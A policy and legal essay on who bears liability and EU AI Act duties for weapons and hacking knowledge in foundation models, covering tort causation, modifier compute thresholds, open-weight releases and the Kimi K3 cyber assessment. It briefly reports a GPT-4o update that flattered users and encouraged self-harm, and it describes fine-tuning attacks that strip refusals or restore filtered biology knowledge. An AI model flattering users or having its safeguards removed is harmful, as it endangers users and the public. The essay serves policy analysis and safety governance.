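In a weapons case, the attacker is most to blame, and courts often hold that a deliberate crime breaks the chain of responsibility. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, victims sued a maker of ammonium nitrate fertiliser, arguing that it could have produced a version that would not explode. In Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives (1998), a federal appeals court rejected the claim, holding that the bombers' crime was the legal cause. Another federal appeals court rejected a similar claim about the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center. Both claims closely resemble the argument for filtering, since the plaintiffs wanted the danger removed from a useful product.

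An upstream developer's lawyers would probably start with these cases. But the law makes an exception when the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. In 2003 a federal judge let claims over the September 11 attacks proceed against Boeing, whose cockpit doors were supposed to keep hijackers out. Foundation model developers now publish tests of whether their models could help someone make a weapon, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss-120b, so they can hardly say they never imagined such an attacker.

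Even if the claim survives, the victims may lose most of their damages because a jury assigns them to the attacker. If the jury gave the attacker 70% of the responsibility and split the remaining 30% between A and B as before, A's share would be $18 million and B's $12 million. With several liability and a bankrupt B, the victims would collect $19.2 million of their $100 million. Some American states avoid this by refusing to compare a company's carelessness with a deliberate crime. The EU directive also avoids it, because a third party's act does not reduce a manufacturer's liability for a defect that also caused the damage.

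### Proving that the model made a difference

A victim must usually show that the harm would probably not have happened without the defect. Let p₀ be an attacker's chance of success without the model's help, and p₁ the chance with it. If the model never makes an attacker less likely to succeed, then among attacks that succeed with its help, the share that needed it is

(p₁ − p₀) ÷ p₁

This exceeds one half only if p₁ is more than twice p₀. If the model raises an attacker's chances from 20% to 30%, it accounts for a third of the successful attacks. Yet in each lawsuit the odds are two to one that the attack would have succeeded anyway, so unless victims have better evidence about their own cases, they all lose and the developer pays nothing, even though its model increased successful attacks by half.

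If B kept its logs, they might provide better evidence, such as a record of the attacker asking why an experiment had failed and getting an answer that fixed it. A would then argue that the attacker could have got the same answer from a rival's unfiltered model. That argument gets stronger as more models contain the same knowledge, even though each developer could make it about all the others.

The EU directive helps victims prove their claims. Courts can order companies to disclose relevant evidence, and they presume a defect if a company refuses. A court must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the defect or link is likely. The company can still rebut the presumption, and it might succeed if the attacker had a 20% chance of success on his own.

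### When the damage exceeds the company

A company cannot lose more than it has. In the earlier example, Firm A's $2 million filter reduced expected harm to outsiders by $10 million. One way to get that figure is an attack that would cause $20 billion of damage, with the filter cutting its yearly probability from 0.1% to 0.05%. If A's assets are worth $1 billion, its own calculation is different:

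benefit to the public = 0.0005 × $20 billion = $10 million

benefit to A = 0.0005 × $1 billion = $500,000

Company A saves money by not filtering, even if courts make no errors and hold it liable for all the harm. Filtering would be worth its cost to A only if A had at least $4 billion to lose. Some upstream developers have that much, but few downstream firms do, and the owners of a failing company have even less reason to worry about a distant lawsuit.

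The same limit applies to the theory that the law should charge the cheapest cost avoider, because a charge after the event works only if the firm can pay it. For the largest harms, this is a strong argument for requiring the filter before release, or for making the developer arrange the money in advance. US law takes the second approach for nuclear power. Each reactor operator must carry private insurance, and after a serious accident all operators contribute to a common fund, in return for a cap on their liability.

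### Indemnities and insurance

Companies can shift these losses by contract. One way is an indemnity, a promise to cover someone else's liability. Leading developers have offered indemnities to business customers since 2023, mainly for copyright claims. For misuse, the customer often indemnifies the developer against claims arising from how the customer uses the model. Contracts also tend to cap what the developer owes the customer, commonly at about a year's fees.

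These terms do not bind the victims, who did not agree to them. If B had promised to indemnify A in full and both were solvent, B would pay the whole $100 million. If B were bankrupt and liability were joint, A would pay the victims $100 million and recover perhaps $10 million from B's estate. An indemnity from a small firm is therefore worth least in the kind of disaster the developer wanted it for. It can also do harm before any disaster, because a developer that thinks its customers carry the risk has less reason to filter.

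Insurance addresses the solvency problem. If A required every licensee to carry $50 million of cover, B's $40 million share would be available even if B were insolvent. An insurer might also charge less for a filtered model, which would give B a reason to prefer one.

Insurers price risks from past losses, and they have almost no loss data for AI-assisted weapons. A single widely used model could also produce claims against hundreds of policyholders at once, so spreading the risk across many customers gives less protection than it does with house fires. Since January 2026, insurers in the United States have had access to standard wording that excludes generative AI from general liability policies. Many commercial policies already exclude biological and chemical attacks. A law that required cover for hazardous knowledge would probably need to limit the amount and have a common fund or the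 government back it.

### Bills in the United States

American liability law is mostly state law. A California statute in force since January 2026 bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The company can still dispute causation or blame another firm, so the statute removes one defense but does not settle how firms divide the damages.

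Two federal bills from 2025 would go further, one by expanding developers' liability and the other by limiting it. The AI LEAD Act, from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would classify AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court for defective design or inadequate warnings. A deployer that substantially modified a system could be liable as a developer. The RISE Act, from Senator Cynthia Lummis, would protect developers from some claims when professionals such as doctors use their systems, provided that the developers publish enough about how the systems work and where they fail. This protection resembles the knowledgeable-buyer defence. It would do little in a poisoning case, because it concerns mistakes in a professional's work for clients.

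Sponsors must reintroduce either bill if it has not become law by the end of the current Congress on 3 January 2027. The AI LEAD Act bears more directly on hazardous knowledge than the other bill. It would establish that a model is a product and restrict contract terms that unreasonably limit developers' liability to deployers. But victims would still have to prove that the model made a difference, and the Act would not provide money for damages that a bankrupt company could not pay.

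## The EU AI Act and the line between developer and modifier

The European Union's AI Act gives firms duties before anyone is harmed, whereas courts divide the costs afterwards. Most of the Act's duties for foundation models fall on the "provider", the body that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. A firm that modifies another company's model usually isn't its provider, but it can become one. Whether a modifier has to look for hazardous knowledge therefore depends mostly on whether the law treats it as a provider.

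The duties for general-purpose AI models, roughly the Act's term for foundation models, have applied since 2 August 2025. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, postponing the rules for high-risk systems but leaving the main duties of model providers in place.

### What each firm owes

Article 53 covers every provider of a general-purpose model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The provider must keep technical documents for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The provider must also give information to firms that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary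 of the training content.

Providers must give downstream firms enough information to have a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do. According to a European Commission question-and-answer page, this includes the type and origin of the training data and how the provider curated them. A small firm such as the maker of the clinical-notes tool needs a plain statement of what the developer filtered, and this information comes close to that. But Article 53 doesn't require providers to mention weapons knowledge, and it lets them protect trade secrets. A developer could probably write only that it removes "harmful content". A downstream firm that thinks the information falls short can complain to the AI Office.

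Article 55 is the part of the Act that matters most for hazardous knowledge. It adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also add a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are comparable. Providers must test these models, including by attacking their safeguards, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft.

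The systemic-risk duties reach far fewer companies than Article 53. When the guidelines came out, the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above the lower compute level, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. The people who drafted the safety chapter of the Commission's voluntary code say in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu that they assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties.

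Article 25 concerns finished systems in uses that the Act classes as high-risk, such as hiring. A firm becomes the provider of such a system if it puts its own name on it, substantially modifies it, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider is then no longer the system's provider but must help the new one. The amended text, in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lists technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing as part of that help. The original provider can avoid this duty by stating clearly that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

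A company that supplies a model for a high-risk system must agree in writing what information and access it will give. Free and open-source components are exempt from this rule unless they are general-purpose models.

These duties mostly don't apply to hazardous knowledge, though they would be useful if they did. A system is classed as high-risk based on its intended purpose, so a chemistry assistant isn't high-risk just because its model could explain how to make a poison. The rules also won't apply until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

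### Filtering in the Code of Practice

Article 55 doesn't mention filtering. Providers of systemic-risk models can show that they comply by following a voluntary chapter, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). Every signatory must assess risks that include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and offensive hacking. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports that the chapter lists filtering and cleaning the training data as a safety measure that may be appropriate. Other examples are changing the model's behaviour, releasing it in stages and giving deployers tools to reduce the risk.

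A developer could therefore sign the code, leave all the dangerous virology in its model and rely on refusals, if it could show that the remaining risk was acceptable. But this becomes harder to defend as filtering spreads, because under the code appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method conclusively rules out the risk. Safeguards should also withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, given how the developer releases the model. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering withstood far more fine-tuning than protections added after training, so the developer of an open-weight model would have some trouble explaining why it had used only those protections.

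The 2026 amendment limited the code's legal effect by removing the Commission's power to approve a code and give it general validity throughout the EU. According to the amending law, following a code also doesn't create a legal presumption that a provider complies. A company that refuses to sign must show in some other way that it meets Article 55 and, according to the guidelines, should expect more requests for information.

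### Enforcement before and after training

Only the Commission enforces these duties, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand documents and test a model itself or appoint experts to do so. If these tests raise serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, it can require the provider to reduce that risk. It can also restrict a model's sale or have the model recalled.

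These powers are strongest once a model is on the market, when filtering its training data would mean paying for a second pretraining run. A provider ordered to act under them would probably choose refusal training or an external filter instead. Neither would affect copies of an open-weight model that are already in circulation.

The notification rule gives the AI Office a better opportunity to influence filtering. A provider must tell the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10^25 FLOP. Because companies allocate computing in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main pretraining run starts. It also encourages informal cooperation during training. The AI Office could use that first contact to ask what the company plans to filter, while the company can still change the model cheaply, but the provider doesn't have to wait for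 approval.

In its guidelines, the Commission accepts that removing material from a model late can be expensive. Providers that placed a model on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, and need not retrain it or make it unlearn material where this is impossible or disproportionately burdensome. They must explain such cases in their copyright policy and training summary, which suggests that the Commission had mainly copyrighted text in mind, rather than information about weapons.

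### When a modifier becomes a provider

The Act says that firms can modify a general-purpose model into a new one but doesn't say when the modifier becomes a provider. The Commission's answer is that this happens only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicative test, it compares computing:

computing used for the modification > ⅓ × computing used to train the original model

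The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission approved their content in July 2025. BioDiritto's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for providers of general-purpose AI* (2025) summarises a November 2025 version with the same threshold.

Many modifiers can't do this calculation because the developer hasn't published its figure. If a modifier can't reasonably know or estimate it, the guidelines substitute a third of the level that defines the original model's class:

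- for a model with systemic risk, 10^25 ÷ 3 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP
- for any other general-purpose model, 10^23 ÷ 3 ≈ 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP

The substitute test can be much stricter than the real one. Suppose a developer used 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train a model. A modifier that knew this figure could use up to 10^26 FLOP without becoming a provider, but one that didn't could use only a thirtieth as much. By withholding the figure, the developer shifts legal duties onto its customers, though few of them will ever train at either scale.

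The threshold applies only to firms other than the original provider. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) points out that further training by the original provider, or on its behalf, always counts as part of the same model's lifecycle. The provider's existing duties continue however much it changes the model. With hosted fine-tuning, it may be unclear who modifies the model, since the customer picks the examples and the developer's machines change the parameters. The guidelines suggest that control over the weights may be an important factor, which would tend to make the host responsible.

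Nor does the test add up a series of modifications. If five firms in turn each use 30% of the computing that had gone into the version they received, the final model has taken

1.3^5 ≈ 3.7 times the original computing

and no modifier has crossed the threshold. Chains of that length exist, since one IBM model on Hugging Face had descendants over five generations, though most of those firms surely did much less training.

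A downstream firm can also become a provider without modifying anything. If an upstream developer clearly excludes its model from the EU market and a downstream firm builds it into a product sold there, the downstream firm counts as the model's provider under the guidelines. A ten-person company could then have to document a pretraining run it knows almost nothing about. In practice it would have to choose another model, which is probably the intended result.

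### The modifier's duties

A modifier that becomes the provider of an ordinary general-purpose model has fairly light duties. It must document only its own changes and the data it added, and its copyright policy and training summary need to cover only that data. If it is outside the EU, it must normally appoint a representative there.

If the original model has systemic risk, the guidelines presume that the modified version does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and comply with Article 55. The guidelines limit the Article 53 documents to the modification, but their separate passage on systemic-risk models contains no such limit. Some summaries blur this distinction. Orrick writes that a modifier's obligations are limited to the modification, and the Commission says much the same on its question-and-answer page. A modifier could argue for the limit by citing the general statement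 in the Act's introductory text that a modifier's obligations should cover only its modification. The argument would be awkward in practice, because a firm can't test the hazardous knowledge in its modification separately from the rest of the model.

Under the Act, a firm that modifies a systemic-risk model enough to count as its developer has to assess all the weapons knowledge it inherited, including knowledge from documents it has never seen. The firm takes on the upstream developer's duties but can't filter the original pretraining data, which was that developer's best tool. It therefore has good reason to ask what the developer filtered before choosing a base model.

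A modifier below the threshold has no obligations under Article 55, but its changes are still legally relevant. The European Commission justifies the threshold partly by arguing that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how larger modifications will affect systemic risk. This implies that the provider should take account of smaller modifications it can foresee. A developer that lets customers fine-tune its model on biology papers should therefore consider in its risk assessment what removed knowledge they might restore.

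These rules also determine duties only under the AI Act. A fine-tuner far below the one-third compute threshold may still be a manufacturer under the Product Liability Directive if its change was substantial, and may owe damages for harm that the AI Act did not require it to prevent.

### Composer and a few thousand biology papers

Cursor's coding model Composer 2 is one of the few known modifications large enough to cross the threshold. By its own figures, Cursor used about three times as much computing as the base model, Kimi K2.5, had taken, which comes to

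3 ÷ ⅓ = 9 times the threshold

On these figures, Cursor was a provider and not only a customer of Moonshot. That doesn't depend much on how Cursor counted its computing. Composer 2 would fall under the threshold only if the Commission excluded about eight ninths of the computing Cursor used.

Cursor may also have had systemic-risk duties, even if Kimi's developer didn't. Under the guidelines, a new model's total training compute includes the compute used to train any existing weights it builds on. Composer 2's total was four times Kimi's, so it passed the 10^25 FLOP threshold if Kimi took more than 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, as a model with a trillion parameters probably did. Cursor put its own share of Composer 2.5's compute at 85%, so that model passed the threshold if Kimi took more than 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

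EleutherAI's fine-tuning attacks are at the other extreme. The researchers trained their filtered models for up to 300 million tokens on papers about dangerous biology, after pretraining on 550 billion. The model was the same size throughout, so the number of tokens gives a good estimate of the share of computing:

300 million ÷ 550 billion ≈ 0.00055, or about 0.05%

⅓ ÷ 0.00055 ≈ 600 times below the threshold

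The base model took about 3.14 × 10^22 FLOP to train, so it wouldn't normally count as a general-purpose model under the guidelines. The substitute threshold of 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP is more than the compute used in its entire training run.

| Modification | Computing compared with the original training | Compared with the threshold | Probable effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 | 300% | 9 times as much | Much better coding, little or no new weapons biology |
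| Composer 2.5 | 567% | 17 times as much | Better coding, including some skills useful for hacking |
| 300 million tokens of sensitive biology | 0.05% | One 600th as much | Part of the filtered biology restored |

Even the biology run was much larger than the fine-tuning needed to break a model's refusals. In 2023, Qi and colleagues broke GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals with ten examples, for less than 20 cents. An equally cheap attack on a systemic-risk model would give the attacker access to the model's knowledge, but the attacker would not become a provider.

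The share of computing is therefore a poor measure of how much danger a modification adds to a model. It is a better measure of general capability, since a firm seldom spends three times the cost of the original training without improving something. It also picks out firms that can afford serious safety tests, since a third of the pretraining time for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is 700,000 chip-hours, or about $1.6 million at the March 2026 contract price. These are decent reasons to impose duties above the threshold, but they don't justify ignoring every modification below it.

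The Commission could argue that someone who deliberately restored weapons knowledge with a small training run had become a provider. It calls the threshold of one-third of the original model's training compute "indicative", and the underlying test is whether the change was significant, including whether it significantly changed systemic risk. But a company could fairly object that the Commission's public explanation says modifiers become providers specifically when they use more than a third.

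### Why filtering doesn't get a model out of the class

A developer whose model was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP can argue that the model shouldn't count as having systemic risk. If the argument succeeds, the developer no longer has to meet the Article 55 duties. A developer that had removed weapons knowledge from its model might seem to have a good case.

Under the guidelines, a developer can rely on evidence that its model is less capable than the most advanced models, but not on the argument that existing or planned mitigations make the model safe. It can instead count those mitigations towards its duty to reduce risk. The developer must keep meeting its Article 55 duties while the Commission considers its arguments.

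Filtering fits awkwardly into this scheme because it is both a mitigation and a way of preventing a capability from arising. The Commission invites developers who contest the classification to describe how they selected and processed their data, but this is unlikely to help a developer whose only difference from its rivals is a biology filter. The classification depends on whether a model matches the most advanced models in general, so a model that writes software as well as they do will stay in the class even if it lacks knowledge of virology.

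A developer gets no exemption from the AI Act for filtering. If evaluation and reporting cost it $10 million a year either way, the Act gives it a financial reason to spend $2 million on filtering only if filtering saves at least that much on other safeguards or makes a fine or a recall sufficiently less likely. Filtering might do so for an open-weight model, because the developer has few other lasting safeguards. A company that hosts its model may find it cheaper to block dangerous answers.

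The Commission's rule is still the better one. If mitigations could take a model out of the class, the developer would no longer have to test whether they worked, and could use refusal training to avoid the duty as easily as filtering. Even a well-filtered model needs testing. The Commission could reward filtering without giving up these checks, for instance by accepting fewer repeat biology tests on later versions of a model whose filter had worked well. That would lower the cost for careful developers and leave the cybersecurity and incident duties unchanged.

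### The open-source exemption

The Act exempts some providers of open-source models from writing technical documents for the AI Office and information for downstream firms. Those outside the EU also do not have to appoint a representative. All exempt providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

To qualify, a provider must publish the model's weights, architecture and information on how to use it, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model. The provider can't charge for access or require a separate commercial licence, though it can sell optional support. A model doesn't qualify if its licence bans commercial use or requires firms above a certain number of users to get a further licence. The guidelines allow proportionate safety terms, such as restrictions on applications that would seriously endanger the public, and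 fair checks on users' identity.

The exemption for open models doesn't apply to those with systemic risk, whose providers must meet all the obligations in Articles 53 and 55. For other open models, it reduces the information available to downstream firms, even though these are the models such firms have the most freedom to change. The published usage information must cover the model's capabilities and limitations, but a firm that fine-tunes an exempt model has no right to the fuller account of data curation that a paying customer gets. The Commission's reasoning that open models are already transparent is only partly true for hazardous knowledge, because anyone can test the weights but can't tell from them which documents the developer removed.

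OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b seems to fall on the exempt side. BioDiritto describes a method in the guidelines that multiplies the number of chips by their running time, top speed and rate of use. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second at its peak, so even if every chip had run flat out, pretraining would have taken

2.1 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 10^15 ≈ 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP

This estimate is rough, because real chips run well below their peak, while later training adds to the total. If it is right, Article 55 required neither OpenAI's biosecurity filter nor its tests of what an attacker could do with the weights, unless the Commission designated the model. OpenAI did both anyway, but a less careful company could release a similar model under the same exemption without either.

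### The case for a high threshold

The Commission set the bar for modifiers so high partly because, as it explains on its question-and-answer page, the vast majority of developers should be able to build on existing models without an excessive regulatory burden. In its guidelines, it adds that a modification above the threshold will probably use a lot of new data, which makes the copyright and documentation duties worthwhile. It also acknowledges that few modifications reached this level in 2025 and calls the test "primarily forward-looking".

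The concern about small firms is a strong one. Imposing full Article 55 duties on every firm that fine-tunes a systemic-risk model would be absurd for a ten-person company, and most of those duties would add nothing to public safety. But this justifies exempting small modifiers from only some of a large developer's duties, and even Williams and colleagues would keep targeted duties for them in reserve.

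The Commission also defends using a share rather than a fixed amount. Training a large model on a given set of data takes more computing than training a small one, so a fixed limit would fall more heavily on firms that adapt large models. A share is fair to those firms, but it gives modifiers a larger allowance as the base model grows, and changes to the largest models are likely to matter most to the public. In the example of a model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, a modifier can use up to 10^26 FLOP without becoming a provider. A company that trained a new model from scratch with a tenth of that allowance would have to notify the Commission and assess the model's systemic risk.

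Computing power is at least easy to measure, so a firm can work out its legal position before it starts. A test based on danger would be less predictable, because a firm might learn only afterwards that its fine-tuning had weakened the model's refusals. That is a serious drawback if the rule triggers a long list of duties, but less so if it only requires the firm to fix the problem.

### Other places to draw the line

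California came close to adopting a fixed limit in 2024 with SB 1047, a bill covering models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and cost over $100 million to train. A firm that fine-tuned one of them would have become the developer of a new covered model if it used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and spent more than $10 million. Below that, the original developer would have had to take reasonable care to prevent modified versions from causing critical harm, including mass casualties from chemical or biological weapons. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting among other things that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered.

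For a base model of exactly 10^26 FLOP, the Californian limit was 30% of the original computing, nearly the same as the European one. For a model ten times larger it was 3%, while the European limit is still a third. Neither would catch a targeted run. By the usual approximation of six operations per parameter per token, teaching 300 million tokens of biology to a model that uses a trillion parameters for every token takes

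6 × 10^12 × 3 × 10^8 = 1.8 × 10^21 FLOP

which is more than 16,000 times below SB 1047's figure. The main practical difference was that SB 1047 said outright that the original developer was responsible for smaller modifications, whereas under the EU guidelines one has to infer it.

The EU has recently taken a different approach to another kind of harm, with the 2026 amendment banning AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers systems made for that purpose, as well as systems where such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. The European Parliament and Council list "data cleaning" among the possible safeguards, along with refusal training and filters on what users ask and receive. Safeguards must address foreseeable workarounds that don't need significant technical changes.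 What counts as reasonable can depend on whether the provider hosts the system or releases it openly.

This rule applies to whoever puts the system on the market and doesn't mention computing, so it can reach a downstream firm that builds an app on someone else's model. It also lets each firm choose a safeguard it can provide. A similar rule for weapons knowledge would cover the chemistry assistant that Article 25 misses. It would be harder to enforce, because an inspector can recognise a forbidden image at once but may need a virologist to judge whether an answer about growing a virus is dangerous. It would also have to accompany Article 55 rather than replace it, because it would cover upstream developers only when they sold finished systems of their own.

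A narrower option is to give modifiers a direct duty based on what they do. The law could forbid firms to train weapons knowledge into a general-purpose model, or to train its refusals out, however much computing power they use. It could exempt authorised safety research and vetted laboratories. Firms that adapt models for ordinary business would have almost nothing to pay, because they don't want to do either. The ban wouldn't stop an anonymous attacker, but it would cover a company that openly sold models with the safeguards removed.

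Accidental damage needs a different remedy, because a firm that fine-tunes on harmless records can't comply with a ban on something it doesn't know it is doing. The model has to be retested, usually by the host if the fine-tuning is hosted, since the host has the private tests. If the weights were downloaded, only the modifier can retest the model. A short standard test, provided free by the AI Office or a trusted evaluator, would be a much smaller burden than Article 55. There is a good case for requiring retesting of models with systemic risk, but the case is weak for other models, at least until there is better evidence that small modifications of less capable models cause serious harm.

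## When anyone can download the model

A duty to retest a model after fine-tuning works only if a regulator can find the firm that fine-tuned it. Once the model's weights are public, even its developer may not know that the firm exists.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. After outside testers found that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o flattered users and encouraged self-harm, the company restored the previous version. It couldn't have done that with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. A developer can take down its download page, but existing copies keep working. The developer can't see what people ask those copies, and anyone running one can leave out the external filters. People have fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards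 (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026), and many of these people have never paid the developer anything.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on its own service on 16 July 2026. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) calls it the first open model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Within three days, demand had exceeded the company's computing capacity and it had stopped taking new subscriptions, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Moonshot published the weights on 27 July, which let other companies serve those customers. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, counted seven providers already selling access through one marketplace.

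Four days before the weights came out, the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One of the two hacking tests it relied on, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the best open model at hacking in June. K3 never ran code of its choice on the target, which the most capable models did for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

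The other test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best US models reached step 28.5. But one of K3's ten attempts succeeded completely. If every attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would succeed at least once with probability

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65

Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the success rate, and the simulated network had no defenders to notice the failures. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attack, and the two institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended business networks if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

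The assessment did not cover biology or chemistry, and it reports no attempt to find out what further training could add. Moonshot's next model, K3.1 Pro, gives some idea. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as K3 with much more compute used in later training. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks on the company's own hacking test and K3.1 Pro solved 81.0%. Few outsiders could afford that much training, but anyone with K3's weights is free to try. A test before an open release should therefore include fine-tuned copies, as OpenAI's did for gpt-oss-120b.

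NVIDIA, which also offers K3, tells users that they are responsible for adding guardrails before deployment. A responsible firm that built on K3 after 27 July could still restrict the model's tools, require a person to approve risky actions and retest refusals after fine-tuning. It could also use K3 to look for flaws in its own software. These measures protect the firm and its customers, but they have no effect on anyone else's copy.

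### Which costs can still fall downstream

A government can order a known domestic firm, such as the maker of the clinical-notes tool, to do safety work on its copy. A foreign firm might do the same work to satisfy its customers, but the government can't easily inspect it. An anonymous modifier can ignore the order at little risk, and a malicious one may have downloaded the model to remove its safeguards.

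Charging downstream users is also difficult. In the earlier example, Firm A recovered its $2 million by adding $20,000 to each licence. Moonshot AI licenses K3 to most users for free, so it has no licence fee to raise for them. It could charge more for its hosted service, but most of the providers Willison counted sell K3 at the same price and could keep their customers if Moonshot raised its price. An open developer with no hosted service, such as a university laboratory, would have to absorb the whole cost or find a sponsor.

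Damages also work poorly against anonymous, foreign or malicious modifiers of a downloaded model. Victims can't collect from someone nobody can identify, and a judgment against a foreign firm may be worthless unless a court in that country enforces it. A malicious modifier is unlikely to have enough money to pay a large claim, or insurance that covers a deliberate crime. Downstream liability still works against known firms, which remain liable for their own products, but these firms are the least likely to cause a catastrophe on purpose.

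K3's licence disclaims all of Moonshot's liability, though this can't bind a victim who never accepted the licence. A victim in Manchester would still have to collect from a company in Beijing, so shifting liability to the developer doesn't guarantee payment.

### The case for a duty before release

Hardly anyone disputes that release is permanent, and the argument for moving the duty upstream begins there. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, states that people who host an open-weight model themselves can circumvent its safeguards, however well those safeguards resist clever prompts.

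The argument also assumes that some people will misuse their copies and that the model will make those people more dangerous than they would be without it. Misuse is already common with image models. Casper and colleagues report that modified open models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse images.

How much danger a model adds depends on what else attackers can use. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that leading open models are 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones at hacking, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. An attacker might get better help from a closed model, but its developer can watch for misuse and cut off access. K3 could therefore add to the danger even though it was well behind the best models.

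The argument also assumes that at least one measure the developer takes before release will last. The effects of filtering biology out of the training data lasted fairly well in O'Brien and colleagues' small models. Casper and colleagues also cite a study that found filtering ineffective when applied to gpt-oss, and they suggest that filtering works better for whole fields of science than for niche topics.

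The evidence on hacking is worse. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that Moonshot had not set out to train a hacker. It traced the skill to security material in its general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, and cut both for K3.1 Pro. The uncut version had scored 90.5%, so

increase over K3 without the cuts = 90.5 − 33.3 = 57.2 points

increase that the cuts prevented = 90.5 − 81.0 = 9.5 points, or about 17%

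About five sixths of the increase remained. According to Moonshot, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open model, scored 85.7% on the same test. Attackers could get a slightly better hacking model elsewhere, so the cuts probably did little for public safety.

The final premise is that nobody downstream can do this work instead, which is true of filtering the original pretraining data. Together, the premises make a good case that a developer should filter out dangerous biology before it publishes weights, but they don't show that it should pay the full cost. Filtering removes too little hacking knowledge, so the developer's main remaining choice there is whether and when to publish.

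Delaying the release of weights can be useful in itself. Moonshot ran K3 on its own service for 11 days before releasing the weights, which gave the two institutes time for a short assessment. UK AISI treats the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to find and fix weaknesses using the best closed models, though 11 days isn't long enough to repair much software.

Moonshot's rule is that its open weights shouldn't "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as Baptista reports. Moonshot says K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. The commitment is useful, but Moonshot is comparing a model anyone can run without safeguards with models whose developers can still block requests. A better benchmark would be what attackers can already use without safeguards.

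### Responsibility and control

Dries Buytaert, who founded the open-source web software Drupal, objects to treating release as the only decision that matters. In *Responsibility follows control*, on dri.es, he argues that each party should answer for the choices it controls. Developers would answer for training, testing and release, product builders for what a system can reach and do, and users for deliberate misuse. He compares this to road safety, which has separate rules for car makers, drivers and bars. In many US states, a bar that serves a visibly drunk customer can be liable if that customer then causes a crash.

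This view conflicts with the upstream argument much less than it seems to, because removing knowledge and deploying a model are separate tasks. Suppose a hospital's supplier connects K3 to a patient database and lets it run commands without approval, and the model deletes the records. No filter on Moonshot's training data would have prevented that, and the supplier should answer for it. But if a criminal uses a private copy of an unfiltered model to get instructions for growing a virus, no product builder is involved. The developer controlled the training data and the release, so it is responsible for both under Buytaert's own principle.

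The remaining disagreement is about blocking a release. Buytaert would allow a government to block one only with clear evidence that the model would make mass-casualty or comparable harm much easier, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. As of July 2026, he had seen no public evidence that any open model met the first condition. This standard is reasonable if someone has looked for the evidence. The public joint assessment of K3 before its release consisted of two hacking tests, so a government could learn nothing from it about biological risks. Requiring developers to test models before publishing them would make Buytaert's standard much safer to adopt.

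### What would happen to open models

A duty to filter training data, test fine-tuned copies and publish the results would not end open release. OpenAI and Moonshot have done some of this voluntarily and still planned open releases. Critics worry that upstream duties would end open release or leave it to the largest companies. Open release would certainly end if developers had to guarantee that nobody could ever restore dangerous knowledge, because enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, as Casper and colleagues acknowledge.

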